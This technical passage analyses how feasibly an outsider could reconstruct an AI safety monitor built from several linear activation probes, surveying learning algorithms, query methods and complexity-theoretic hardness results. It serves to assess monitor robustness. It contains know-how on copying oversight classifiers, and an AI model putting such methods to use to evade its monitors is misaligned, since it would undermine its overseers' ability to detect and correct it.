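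The region that a vote flags is generally not convex, so Nazarov's bound doesn't apply. The bound from adding the areas still applies, since Klivans and colleagues show that it holds for any yes-or-no combination of half-spaces. For 30 probes, this bound on the area is 12.0, compared with 4.6 for AND or OR.

Near-duplicates can also defeat the purpose of a vote. If three of the probes in a 3-of-5 rule are copies of one another, the vote always matches the verdict of any one copy, because the three together are enough to raise the alarm and the other two can't raise it without them.

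## What can be learned from examples, and how fast

An outsider who has the model's weights and the monitor's verdicts can easily reconstruct a single linear probe from labelled examples. Reconstructing several probes together can be easy or infeasible, depending mostly on the number of dimensions and the margin.

### One half-space

Each labelled activation puts one condition on the unknown weights and threshold. If the probe fires on (3, 0) but does not fire on (1, 1), then 3w₁ > θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. The unknowns appear only in weighted sums, so linear programming can find values that satisfy all the conditions in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Alman and colleagues credit a 1989 paper by Blumer and others with showing that this makes a half-space PAC learnable in polynomial time, whatever distribution the inputs come from.

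The perceptron is an even simpler method that works when there is a margin, meaning that every example is at least ρ from the boundary, measured as a fraction of the longest activation's length. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples, adding the activation to the weights if it wrongly fails to fire and subtracting the activation if it wrongly fires. It makes at most about 1/ρ² mistakes, or 10,000 for ρ = 0.01, in any number of dimensions. *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives its total running time as roughly n/(ρ²ε) for n dimensions and error ε. With 4,096 dimensions and ρ = ε = 0.01, that is about 4 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

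The copy may still be slightly wrong. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) shows that even a half-space that fits all N examples in n dimensions can have an error of order (n/N) ln(N/n). For a million examples in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 2%, ignoring constants.

### How many examples several half-spaces need

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Half-spaces in the plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that aren't on one line, but they can't produce every labelling of any set of four points. In the earlier example, no half-space separates the two safe activations at opposite corners of a square from the two unsafe ones at the other corners. The VC dimension of half-spaces is therefore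 3 in the plane and n + 1 in n dimensions.

For k half-spaces, a counting argument gives an upper limit. One half-space can split N points in at most (eN/(n + 1))^(n+1) ways, so k of them can produce at most the k-th power of that number of labellings. To produce all 2^N labellings, they need

2^N ≤ (eN/(n + 1))^(k(n+1))

This condition fails once N exceeds the order of nk log k. For four probes in 4,096 dimensions, the largest N that satisfies it is about 99,000, or 24 times the VC dimension of a single probe.

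Ignoring constants, a learner needs the VC dimension times (1/ε) ln(1/ε) examples to reach an error of ε. For four probes, this is about 2.3 million examples for an error of 10% and 46 million for 1%. These numbers are large but not prohibitive, since Tran and colleagues collected 2.75 million labelled activations per model for one experiment. The number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the number of probes.

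Any intersection of four half-spaces that fits this many examples is accurate enough, so the remaining obstacle is the computing time needed to find one. Examples inside the polytope are flagged under an AND rule and permitted under an OR rule, and the reverse holds for those outside. If the labels showed which facet each outside example violated, the learner could solve a separate linear program for each facet. The labels don't show this, which is the credit assignment problem, and 1,000 outside examples can be assigned to the four facets in 4^1000 ways.

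### Weak learning and boosting

The fastest known algorithms start by finding a weak hypothesis, a rule that is right on slightly more than half of the examples, instead of looking for the whole polytope at once. They then improve on it by boosting, which gives more weight to the examples the rule got wrong, finds another weak hypothesis on the reweighted examples, and repeats this many times. The final prediction is a weighted vote of the weak hypotheses.

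If each weak hypothesis is right with probability at least ½ + γ on its weighted examples, the common boosting method AdaBoost reduces the error on the training examples to at most e^(−2γ²T) after T rounds. Getting below 1% takes about 2.3/γ² rounds, which is 920 for γ = 0.05 and 2.3 million for γ = 0.001. A very small advantage is therefore enough in principle but takes a lot of computation in practice. AdaBoost outputs a weighted vote of the weak hypotheses, which is usually not an intersection of half-spaces, so this is not proper learning.

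### Two half-spaces on arbitrary data

The standard approach used to be replacing the hidden rule with the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree D is a weighted sum of products of up to D of the n entries, so linear programming can find its coefficients, but there are about n^D of them. Alexander Sherstov proved that an intersection of two half-spaces may need a degree proportional to n, which makes this approach's running time at least exponential in n.

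Alman and colleagues get around this with the first algorithm for two arbitrary half-spaces whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in n. For example, when the threat and payment probes are joined by AND, the threat probe nearly always fires on activations from blatantly threatening conversations. The verdict on those activations therefore depends only on the payment probe, which linear programming can find. The algorithm isn't given the threat direction, so it has to guess it.

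1. The learner adds an extra entry of 1 to every activation, which turns the threshold into one more weight. It then stretches and rescales the data so that they spread about evenly in all directions. After this, for any hidden direction w, at least one example in 4n is at least 1/(2√n) from the boundary.
2. It draws a random direction g, with length about 1. Usually w·g is only about 1/√n in size. The learner needs a lucky draw in which w·g is more like 1/n^(1/4), and the chance of this is about 2^(−√n), ignoring logarithmic factors.
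3. It keeps only the examples for which g·x is large. If g was lucky, an example well inside the first half-space is at least n^(7/3) times as likely to be kept as an example outside it. Nearly all the examples that remain are then inside the first half-space.
4. In this region the labels come almost entirely from the second half-space, so the learner takes about n ln n of the examples there and fits a half-space to them by linear programming.
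5. It predicts with that half-space inside the region and with the more common label everywhere else. If this isn't right on noticeably more than half of the sample, it draws a new g.
6. It boosts the weak hypotheses.

The examples far from the first boundary may mostly be outside it. In that case, the learner keeps the examples for which g·x is very negative and predicts "outside" for them, because nearly all of them are outside the first half-space and therefore outside the intersection.

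The region contains only about 2^(−√n) of the data, so each weak hypothesis has a tiny advantage. The running time and the number of examples are both about 2^(√n), again ignoring logarithmic factors. This is far more examples than the VC dimension requires.

In 4,096 dimensions, 2^(√n) is 2^64, far below 2^4096, but this estimate omits factors that matter a great deal at this size. The proof requires w·g ≥ 10√(ln n)/n^(1/4), which is 3.6 here, while g has a length of only about 1. The chance of drawing such a g is roughly 2^(−38,000). With these constants, the method only starts to beat 2^n at around a million dimensions. Alman and colleagues chose them for a clean proof about very large n, so the result in its present form is important as theory but isn't a threat to a monitor.

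For more than two half-spaces, the algorithm looks for a region where all of them are nearly constant. It can't simply fix one after another, because the region that fixes the second may be so small that it consists mostly of exceptions to the first. The learner therefore needs luckier guesses and may have to restart many times, which raises the running time to

2^(√n · (log n)^O(k))

The bound also holds for votes, such as the 2-of-3 rule. But with four probes in 4,096 dimensions, even (log₂ n)⁴ is about 20,000, so the exponent is much larger than n. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) still gives this as the best known algorithm for arbitrary data. Diakonikolas and colleagues call it a central open question whether any algorithm can efficiently learn even two half-spaces in that setting.

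### What a margin changes

Patel and Vempala handle many half-spaces much better by assuming a margin. Every outside example must violate at least one facet by ρ or more, again as a fraction of the longest activation's length. Their weak learner also relies on a lucky guess, here about which examples to use.

The learner draws a large number P of inside examples and a small number M of outside ones, then picks a random half-space from all those that separate the two sets. The aim is to draw M outside examples that all violate the same facet. For the facet that catches the most outside examples, this happens with probability at least about 1/k^M, so the expected number of attempts is at most about k^M.

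When the guess is lucky, the true facet is among the candidates. So are its close neighbours, because the margin leaves room to tilt it slightly without changing any label. In n dimensions these neighbours take up at least about ρⁿ of the space of possible weight vectors. The other candidates include useless half-spaces, which cut off almost no outside inputs. Each outside example rules out all but about 1/P of the useless ones, so after M examples about 1/P^M of them remain. A random pick is probably good if 1/P^M is smaller than ρⁿ, that is, if

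log P > n log(1/ρ) / M

A larger M makes it less likely that all M examples violate the same facet, but a smaller M requires more inside examples. These two effects balance at M = √(n log(1/ρ)/log k). For four probes in 4,096 dimensions with ρ = 0.01, M is about 117, and the chance that all 117 examples violate the same facet could be as low as 4^(−117), or 2^(−234).

Beyond the chosen half-space, most inputs are outside the polytope, so the learner predicts "outside" there and tosses a coin elsewhere. Boosting does the rest, and the total running time is

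2^O(√(n log(1/ρ) log k)) × a polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/ρ

The number of probes now appears only through its logarithm. This nearly matches the known lower bounds when there are many half-spaces.

Real activations rarely have a strict margin, so Patel and Vempala also prove a version for the soft margin. If η is the share of inputs that are only just outside the polytope, the copy's error is at most η + ε. With η = 2% and ε = 1%, it errs on at most 3% of inputs. For an OR rule, the extra errors are mostly inputs that the monitor flags and the copy misses. The learner finds a half-space in which nearly every input is outside the polytope, discards the inputs in it, and repeats on the remainder, instead of taking a vote. The copy is also an intersection of half-spaces, though it may have vastly more facets than the original.

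An older algorithm exploits a wide margin much better. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, describe a method called Alphatron, which scores a new activation x by comparing it with every training example:

h(x) = u(Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x))

Here K measures how similar two activations are after expanding each into products of its entries, and u is an increasing function that turns the sum into a prediction between 0 and 1. On each pass, Alphatron raises αᵢ if its prediction for the i-th example was too low and lowers αᵢ if the prediction was too high.

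A margin helps because it leaves a gap around each boundary with no examples in it. A polynomial can then approximate the probe's sudden jump by rising gradually across the gap. A narrower gap requires a polynomial of higher degree. For k probes with margin ρ, the degree must be roughly (log k)/ρ to keep the total error of the k polynomials small. The coefficients grow exponentially with the degree, which leads to a running time that Patel and Vempala summarise as poly(n, k^O(1/ρ)), where n is the number of dimensions. For a fixed margin, this is polynomial in both n and k.

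The table compares the two bounds for four probes. It leaves out the constants in the exponents and the polynomial factors.

| Dimensions | Margin ρ | Patel and Vempala | Goel and Klivans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 2^233 | 2^200 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2^26 | 2^200 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 2^165 | 2^20 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 2^18 | 2^20 |

With 4,096 dimensions and a margin of 0.01, neither algorithm is feasible. An older bound by Klivans and Servedio, (log k/ρ)^(√(1/ρ) log k), is lower here, at about 2^153, but a machine doing 10^18 operations a second would still need more than 10^20 years. Patel and Vempala's figure falls to about 60 million steps if the dimension is reduced to 50, and Goel and Klivans's falls to about a million if the margin is widened to 0.1, even with all 4,096 dimensions.

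These figures are a guide to what makes learning hard, not estimates of how long a copy would take. A polynomial factor of n² would multiply the million steps by 17 million, which is still only hours of work. A constant of 3 in the exponent would matter more, turning 2^26 into about 2^77, and the constants in Patel and Vempala's proof are at least that large. But these are guarantees for the worst possible data, and ordinary training methods often do well without such a guarantee. For example, Uehara and colleagues fitted 36 facets and reached 94% accuracy.

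The two bounds differ in how much they grow with extra probes. In Patel and Vempala's bound, using 30 probes instead of four raises the 2^26 in the table to 2^40, far less than the 2^233 that comes from going to 4,096 dimensions. In Goel and Klivans's bound, using 30 probes raises the 2^20 to 2^49, while extra dimensions affect only the polynomial factor.

The definition of the margin also matters, because these results use the distance from the facets, whereas a builder may measure the distance to the flagged or permitted region as a whole. As the previous section showed, inputs that are all at least 0.1 from the region's boundary are guaranteed only to violate some facet by 0.005. Using 0.005 instead of 0.1 as the margin would raise Goel and Klivans's bound from 2^20 to 2^400, even though the monitor appeared to have a wide margin.

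### What counts as the dimension

The n in these formulas can be smaller than the length of the activation vector. If a model's activations vary almost entirely along 50 directions, the learner can find those directions by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and then work with n = 50. This requires no labels, so someone with the model's weights can do it without querying the monitor. It fails if a probe uses a direction along which activations vary only a little, because the learner will have discarded that direction.

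A wide margin also makes it possible to reduce the dimension. Projecting the data onto random directions, numbering about 1/ρ² times a logarithmic factor, preserves lengths and angles well enough to keep most of the margin. This takes a few hundred directions or more for ρ = 0.1, but at least 10,000 for ρ = 0.01, which would not reduce the dimension of a 4,096-dimensional space.

Vempala, in *A Random Sampling based Algorithm for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, argues that the true complexity depends on the dimension of the space spanned by the facets' weight vectors. The weight vectors of four probes span at most four dimensions, however long the activations are. A learner that knew that space could ignore everything else, and the problem would be small. Finding the space from the labels is the hard part, and knowing how the data is distributed helps.

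### Data with a known shape

Suppose the activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the monitor flags those with x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 2. Among flagged activations, the variance along x₁ and x₂ is only 0.11, because the rule cuts off most of the range. In every direction perpendicular to both, it is still 1. The learner can therefore find the directions where the variance of the flagged examples is below 1 and look for the boundaries in the plane they span. If the monitor instead flags activations with x₁ > 2 or x₂ > 2, the learner can examine the permitted activations. Their variance along x₁ and x₂ is 0.89, which takes more examples to distinguish from 1.

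Vempala's *Learning Convex Concepts from Gaussian Distributions with PCA* turns this into an algorithm that needs no margin. Its running time is a fixed polynomial in n times a function of ε and the number of relevant directions. For an intersection of k half-spaces, that function can be (k/ε)^O(k). With four probes and a 10% error, it is about 40⁴, or 2.6 million, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

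Another Gaussian method uses the surface area discussed in the previous section. A region with a small surface area can be approximated by a low-degree polynomial, which the learner can fit by regression. Klivans and colleagues used Nazarov's bound to obtain a running time of about n^(log k/ε⁴). This is polynomial in n for fixed k and ε, but with four probes and a 10% error the exponent is around 20,000, which makes the method completely impractical.

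Later work assumes less about the examples the learner is given. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives an algorithm that returns an intersection of half-spaces even when some of the labels are wrong. The algorithm finds a low-dimensional space containing a good answer, then tries a finite grid of intersections within it. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) covers a learner that has only examples from inside the region and compares them with a Gaussian reference. An outsider who sees only the texts that an OR rule permits would be in a similar position. The running time is about n^(log(k/ε)), or roughly 2^64 for four probes in 4,096 dimensions with a 10% error.

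Some of these results extend to log-concave distributions, which are single-peaked distributions such as the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Vempala's algorithm for these distributions takes time n^O(k), but it requires every boundary to pass through the mean of the data. Each probe would then fire on at least 37% of inputs, so the algorithm applies to almost no real monitor. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models* removes this condition for any function of a fixed number of half-spaces. It also tolerates wrong labels, with an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

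Diakonikolas and colleagues assume much less about the shape of the data. They study two half-spaces with margin ρ, for which the best earlier algorithm takes time n^O(log(1/ρ)), or about 2^80 for n = 4,096 dimensions and ρ = 0.01. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in n and 1/ρ if the data are "factorizable", meaning that the part of an activation in the plane of the two weight vectors is statistically independent of the rest. Each part can have any distribution that respects the margin.

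The algorithm first looks for a direction close to that plane. It compares the averages, spread and skewness of the inside and outside examples. If these differ, the algorithm searches for the direction in which they differ most, and independence ensures that this direction is near the plane. If they match, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the data must be skewed within the plane. The algorithm can then use the skewness of the whole dataset, without labels, to list candidate directions and try each one.

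Given such a direction, the learner cuts the data into thin parallel bands across it. Within a band, only one relevant coordinate still varies, and the inside points form a single interval along it. A quadratic function can be positive on that interval and negative on either side, so the learner fits one in each band to get a weak hypothesis, then applies boosting.

This is a theoretical advance, but it gives a builder little reason to worry yet. The proof guarantees only that the skewness is of order ρ¹⁵, which is 10^(−30) for ρ = 0.01. Telling a signal that small from sampling noise would take around 10^60 examples. Independence is also implausible for language models. A threatening conversation tends to differ from others in tone, topic and whom it addresses, so the strength of the threat would predict much of the rest of the activation.

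### When the learner can choose the points

Membership queries remove much of the difficulty, because they let the learner find out which facet an outside example violates. Suppose the AND rule has both thresholds at 2, and the learner knows that (3, 3) is inside and (0, 3) is outside, so the boundary crosses the line between them. The learner queries the midpoint, (1.5, 3), which is outside, so the crossing is between (1.5, 3) and (3, 3). The next midpoint, (2.25, 3), is inside. Each query halves the remaining interval, and after 20 queries the learner knows the crossing point, (2, 3), to within three millionths. That point is on the threat facet, so the learner has solved the credit assignment problem for (0, 3).

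In n dimensions, n points in general position on the same facet determine its boundary. At 20 queries per point, a facet in 4,096 dimensions takes about 82,000 queries. A full algorithm must also check that the points are on the same facet and find facets that the first few lines miss. Stephen Kwek and Leonard Pitt solved these problems in *PAC Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Membership Queries* (1996). Their algorithm learns from random examples plus queries, in time polynomial in both the number of dimensions and the number of half-spaces. Nobody has found an algorithm that learns arbitrary data in polynomial time from random examples alone.

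Queries don't make every version of the problem easy. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) studies the original 1984 model of learning, in which the learner can make queries but receives random examples only from inside the region. Its algorithm for k half-spaces in n dimensions needs a modest number m of examples but about m^(k(n²+1)) queries. For four half-spaces, the exponent is 20 in two dimensions and about 67 million in 4,096 dimensions.

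The advantage of queries also depends on being able to ask about any point. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) studies how many queries a learner needs to label N given points in n dimensions under one unknown half-space. If the learner can make up new points, about n log N queries are enough, which is 82,000 for a million activations in 4,096 dimensions. If it can ask only about the given points, it may in the worst case need a number of queries proportional to N, so it gains little over asking for every label.

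## What cannot be learned quickly, and on what assumptions

The running times in the previous section may be long because the problem is hard, or only because nobody has found a faster algorithm. Theorists have proved several limits on learning. Some apply only to learners that write their copy of the monitor as a polytope or a polynomial, while others apply to every learner but depend on unproved assumptions.

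### Copies that must be polytopes

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket, 2017) summarizes the results for proper learning. Blum and Rivest proved that learning an intersection of two half-spaces is NP-hard if the copy must also be an intersection of two half-spaces. Alekhnovich and others extended this to copies with any fixed number of half-spaces. Khot and Saket showed that the problem remains hard even if the copy only has to do slightly better than guessing.

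Gottlieb and colleagues give a related proof based on colouring the points of a graph so that no two joined points share a colour. Each point gets its own coordinate and an outside example, where that coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. The inside examples are at the origin and halfway between the outside examples of every two joined points. If one facet cut off the outside examples of two joined points, it would also cut off their midpoint, which has to stay inside. Each facet can therefore cut off only examples whose points could share a colour, so the polytope needs as many facets as the graph needs colours.

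Suppose that A is joined to B, and B to C. Two facets are enough, because x_A + x_C > ¾ cuts off A and C, while x_B > ¾ cuts off B. If A and C are joined too, their midpoint becomes an inside example, but the first facet cuts it off, so the polytope needs a third facet. Deciding whether three colours are enough is already NP-hard. (Two colours are easy, so Blum and Rivest's proof for two half-spaces uses a harder colouring problem, in which the constraints can involve more than two points.)

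Gottlieb and colleagues also used this construction to derive a lower bound on the running time. A facet that cuts off s points can have a margin of 1/(4√s), so k facets with margin ρ can cut off k/(16ρ²) points. For four facets and ρ = 0.01, that is 2,500 points. They then assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. ETH is the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, where 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve at most three yes-or-no variables. If ETH holds, colouring also takes exponential time, and finding a polytope with exactly k facets takes at least c^(k/(16ρ²)) steps for some c > 1.

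That bound has lost its premise, because an OpenAI system proved in October 2026 that ETH is false. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, describes the result, an algorithm that handles v variables in time

2^O(v (log log v)² / √log v)

OpenAI published a proof of this bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Three-colouring can be written as a 3-SAT problem with three variables per point, so the algorithm also colours these graphs in less than exponential time. The construction therefore no longer supports an exponential bound for three facets or any other fixed number.

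The new algorithm makes no practical difference at the sizes a monitor involves. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, its exponent stays above the number of variables, v, until v reaches 2^65,536. A sharper bound in OpenAI's manuscript lowers that threshold to 65,536 variables, still far more than the 2,500 points in the example. The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH, so they still stand.

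They also don't cover copies in other forms. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) gives an example where the form matters. If a hidden rule is an OR of three ANDs of yes-or-no features, finding a copy in that form is NP-hard, but a learner can efficiently find an equally accurate copy written as an AND of three-way ORs.

### Copies that are polynomials

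An outsider could instead use the polynomial method from the previous section, which is fast only if the sign of some low-degree polynomial matches the verdict on every input. The lowest degree that works for a rule is called its threshold degree, which is 1 for a single probe.

Let f and g be the verdicts of two probes, with +1 for "fires" and −1 for "silent". The AND rule is the sign of f + g − 1, which equals 1 if both fire and −1 or −3 otherwise. Because f and g jump between two values, this expression is not a polynomial. But if ratios of polynomials p/q and r/s always differ from f and g, respectively, by less than ½, and q and s are always positive, then p/q + r/s − 1 has the same sign as f + g − 1. Multiplying it by qs gives a polynomial with that sign.

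Sherstov's *Optimal Bounds for Sign-Representing the Intersection of Two Halfspaces by Polynomials* (2009) relies on the fact that this method is nearly the best possible when the two probes apply the same rule to separate inputs. The threshold degree then depends on the degree a ratio needs to follow the jump. If a probe's score can be any nonzero whole number from −M to M, that degree is about log M. Sherstov drew the weights at random from a range so wide that M is exponential in the number of dimensions, n. This gave a threshold degree proportional to n, whereas an earlier bound of his had reached only √n.

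Weights like these leave a margin that is exponentially small in n. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite an older algorithm that learns two half-spaces with margin ρ using a polynomial of degree O(log(1/ρ)). For ρ = 0.01, the degree is about 7, ignoring constants. Sherstov's theorem therefore does not rule out copying two probes whose margin is large enough to measure.

Wrong labels make polynomials much less useful, even for one probe. Bhattacharyya and colleagues considered data in which some half-space matches 99% of the labels, with no restriction on which labels are wrong. They proved that it is NP-hard to find a polynomial of any fixed degree whose sign matches even 51% of the labels. An outsider could face such data if the monitor's rule were only approximately linear, because every input where the rule disagrees with the best half-space would look mislabeled.

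### Limits on every learner

A result that covers copies of every form would protect a monitor better, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite work showing that deriving one from P ≠ NP would require a major advance in complexity theory. Researchers therefore start from stronger assumptions, often taken from cryptography. An encryption scheme provides a learning problem in which the examples are encrypted bits, the labels are the original bits, and the rule to learn is decryption with the secret key. Any learner that predicts the labels better than chance breaks the scheme.

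Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used this idea in 2006 by showing that an intersection of n^ε half-spaces in n dimensions, for any fixed ε > 0, can decrypt messages in a scheme by Oded Regev. With ε = ½ and 4,096 dimensions, that is 64 half-spaces. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz later reduced the number to slightly more than log n. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) reduced it further, as did a result by Tiegel that first appeared in 2024. All four results rule out polynomial-time learning in any form.

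| Result | Number of half-spaces in n dimensions | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | n^ε | No polynomial-time algorithm approximates certain lattice problems |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | Grows faster than log n | No polynomial-time algorithm proves that random formulas have no solution |
| Tiegel | Grows faster than log log n | Lattice problems take exponential time, even on a quantum computer |
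| Daniely and Vardi | Grows without limit, however slowly | Local pseudorandom generators exist |

The number of half-spaces grows with the dimension in every row. When the dimension n is 4,096, log₂ log₂ n is about 3.6, but the theorem doesn't show that four probes are hard to learn, because it describes what happens as n increases and doesn't give the constants needed to apply it to a particular dimension.

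Daniely and Vardi's result covers the slowest growth in the number of half-spaces but uses the least standard assumption, which concerns local pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random bits. It is local if each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits. In the learning problem, the seed determines the hidden rule, each example lists the seed bits that one output bit depends on, and the label is that output bit. A learner that runs longer can use more examples, so the generator must produce a longer string, which may require each output bit to depend on more seed bits. Ruling out every polynomial running time therefore takes a number of half-spaces that eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

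### Parallel pancakes

Tiegel's proof hides a direction w inside data that look Gaussian. In every direction perpendicular to w, the data follow a bell curve. Along w, they are concentrated in thin, separate bands, so the distribution looks like a stack of parallel pancakes. The pancakes alternate between inside and outside examples. A learner given w could label every example correctly, but without w it can detect almost nothing unusual in the data.

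A small version shows how the bands can resemble a bell curve. Each example has d coordinates, and its label depends only on w·x.

| Label | Values of w·x, with their probabilities | Mean | Variance | Average cube | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | −1 (½), 1 (½) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside | −√3 (⅙), 0 (⅔), √3 (⅙) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard Gaussian | All values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

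The inside and outside examples have the same average, spread and skewness in every direction, so a learner that compares only these cannot tell them apart. The first difference is in the average of the fourth powers. With more bands, the two classes can match on higher powers too. Tiegel also blurs each value slightly to give the bands some thickness.

In this example, the inside points are those that satisfy 0.5 < (w·x)² < 2. Neither condition is a half-space in the original coordinates, but (w·x)² is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, with weights wᵢwⱼ. If the learner uses these products as its coordinates, each condition becomes a half-space, and the rule is an intersection of two half-spaces in about d²/2 dimensions. In the general construction, each outside band has its own quadratic, which is negative on that band and positive on all the others. An example is inside if every quadratic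 is positive.

To show that the direction is hard to find, Tiegel relates the search to lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. For the basis (4, 1) and (7, 2), one of the shortest non-zero vectors in the lattice is (1, 0), which equals 2 × (4, 1) − (7, 2). Shortest vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but every known method for finding or closely approximating them in d dimensions takes time exponential in d.

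Lattice points can also be divided into evenly spaced parallel layers in many ways. Each way corresponds to a vector in a second lattice, called the dual, and a shorter vector means a wider gap between layers. Blurring the points just enough to hide their positions within each layer, while leaving the widest gaps visible, produces something like a stack of pancakes. Finding the direction of the stack means finding a short vector in the dual lattice.

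The formal proof uses a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Each LWE example consists of a random vector a and the number a·s + e, where s is a secret vector, e is a small random error, and the sum wraps around at a fixed value q, like hours on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. In a continuous version, a is Gaussian, the secret is a direction w, and only the fractional part of the number is kept. The inside examples are those whose fractional part is close to 0, and they lie in evenly spaced bands along w. The outside examples have a fractional part close to ½ and lie halfway between these bands. Bruna, Regev and others proved in 2021 that if an algorithm can tell continuous LWE examples from random ones, a quantum computer can use it to approximate short vectors in any lattice.

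A learner for intersections of half-spaces would provide such an algorithm. Suppose we have a set of labelled examples and want to know whether they are pancakes or plain Gaussian data with coin-toss labels. We expand each example into products, train the learner on half of the examples and test it on the other half. If the labels are coin tosses, any learner will have an error close to 50%. On pancakes, the labels follow an intersection of half-spaces, so the learner's error must be noticeably lower. We don't need to find w, because the test error is enough to tell the two cases apart.

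Tiegel's main improvement was to use fewer half-spaces. Only about 2d + 1 outside bands matter, because the rest contain a negligible share of the data. A degree-4 polynomial can be negative on two outside bands instead of one. This halves the number of half-spaces, but the learner then needs all products of up to four coordinates. The table shows the effect for d = 100.

| Outside bands per polynomial | Degree | Half-spaces | Dimensions after expansion |
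|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 201 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 4 | 101 | about 4.6 million |
| about 100 | about 200 | 2 | more than 10^80 |

The last row shows why the argument doesn't reach two half-spaces. If a lattice problem in 100 dimensions takes around 2^100 steps, or 10^30, then merely reading one expanded example takes far longer than solving the lattice problem. The hardness is still there, but it is no longer large compared with the size of the input. When Tiegel balances the number of half-spaces against the dimension, the result is that no algorithm can learn k half-spaces in n dimensions in time

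n^o(k / (log k + log log n))

For four half-spaces in 4,096 dimensions, the data that are hard to learn from have a margin of about 0.005, ignoring constants. The margin shrinks as the dimension grows, as it must for learning to remain hard, because Goel and Klivans's algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed margin.

### Learners that use only averages

Tiegel also proves a limit that needs no unproved assumption but covers only statistical query (SQ) algorithms. Such an algorithm works from averages instead of individual examples. It can query the average of any function of the example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and each answer may be off by up to τ. Estimating an average that accurately from real data takes about 1/τ² examples.

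The small pancake example shows why accuracy matters. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly guessed direction typically has an overlap of about 1/64 with w. The average fourth powers of the two classes differ by 2 along w but only by 2/64⁴, or about 0.0000001, along the guessed direction, so detecting the difference there would take on the order of 10^14 examples. Each additional power on which the classes agree, starting with the fourth, would weaken the signal by another factor of about 64.

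Tiegel proves that an SQ algorithm for k half-spaces needs either answers more accurate than n^(−Ω(k)) or a number of queries exponential in some power of n. The Ω hides an unspecified constant. The required accuracy soon becomes unattainable if k grows with n, but for a fixed k it corresponds to a number of examples only polynomial in n.

Patel and Vempala describe a lower bound of 2^Ω(√n) for statistical-query (SQ) algorithms that learn √n half-spaces, or 64 in 4,096 dimensions, and their own algorithm nearly matches it. They add that the best algorithms for learning half-spaces and low-degree polynomials fit the SQ model. Daniely and Vardi note that the model covers gradient descent on averages but not stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, because it examines training points individually.

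Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that even two half-spaces take a superpolynomial number of steps to learn, but only for a weaker class of algorithms, which can measure only how well functions of the input correlate with the label. For a margin of ρ no larger than 1/√n, these algorithms need about n^Ω(log(1/ρ)) steps. The researchers' algorithm for factorizable data avoids this limit by also measuring properties of the inputs without their labels, which any outsider with a collection of activations could do.

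### Rules that read a few hidden features

In *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026), Vardi considers half-spaces that each depend on only a few coordinates, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. Each half-space fires if at least one feature on a short list is present, so their intersection is an AND of ORs, the same form as GAVEL's phishing rule. The learner doesn't know which κ of the N features the rule uses.

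Vardi also uses the idea of hiding a decryption rule in Regev's scheme. To decrypt a message, the key's owner multiplies each entry of a vector u by the matching entry of the key and adds up the products, which requires reading the whole input. Vardi instead splits u into blocks and, for each block, lists the result for every possible value of the matching piece of the key. If a piece could take 1,000 values, its list would have 1,000 entries, and the true key would determine which one to read. This makes the input much longer, but decryption reads only one entry per list. Rounding the entries further reduces the number of bits read.

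If no algorithm solves LWE in d dimensions in time 2^o(d), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules, which may each contain up to 2^κ half-spaces, once κ grows faster than log log N × log log log N. Vardi also proves that the rules are hard to learn once κ is of order √log N × (log log N)², under the weaker assumption that LWE takes more than 2^O(d^(2/3)) time.

Neither version implies that a rule that uses only a few features is hard to learn. A learner can try every set of κ out of N features and check whether some rule on those features fits the labels, which takes about N^κ steps. For two yes-or-no features out of 16,384, the learner would have about 134 million pairs to try. Three features would give about 730 billion combinations, which is still feasible for someone with enough computing power.

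### Which assumptions still stand

As of December 2026, ETH is the only premise here that has been disproved. P ≠ NP remains unproved, but nothing has weakened it. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) judges that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October brings P versus NP closer to an answer.

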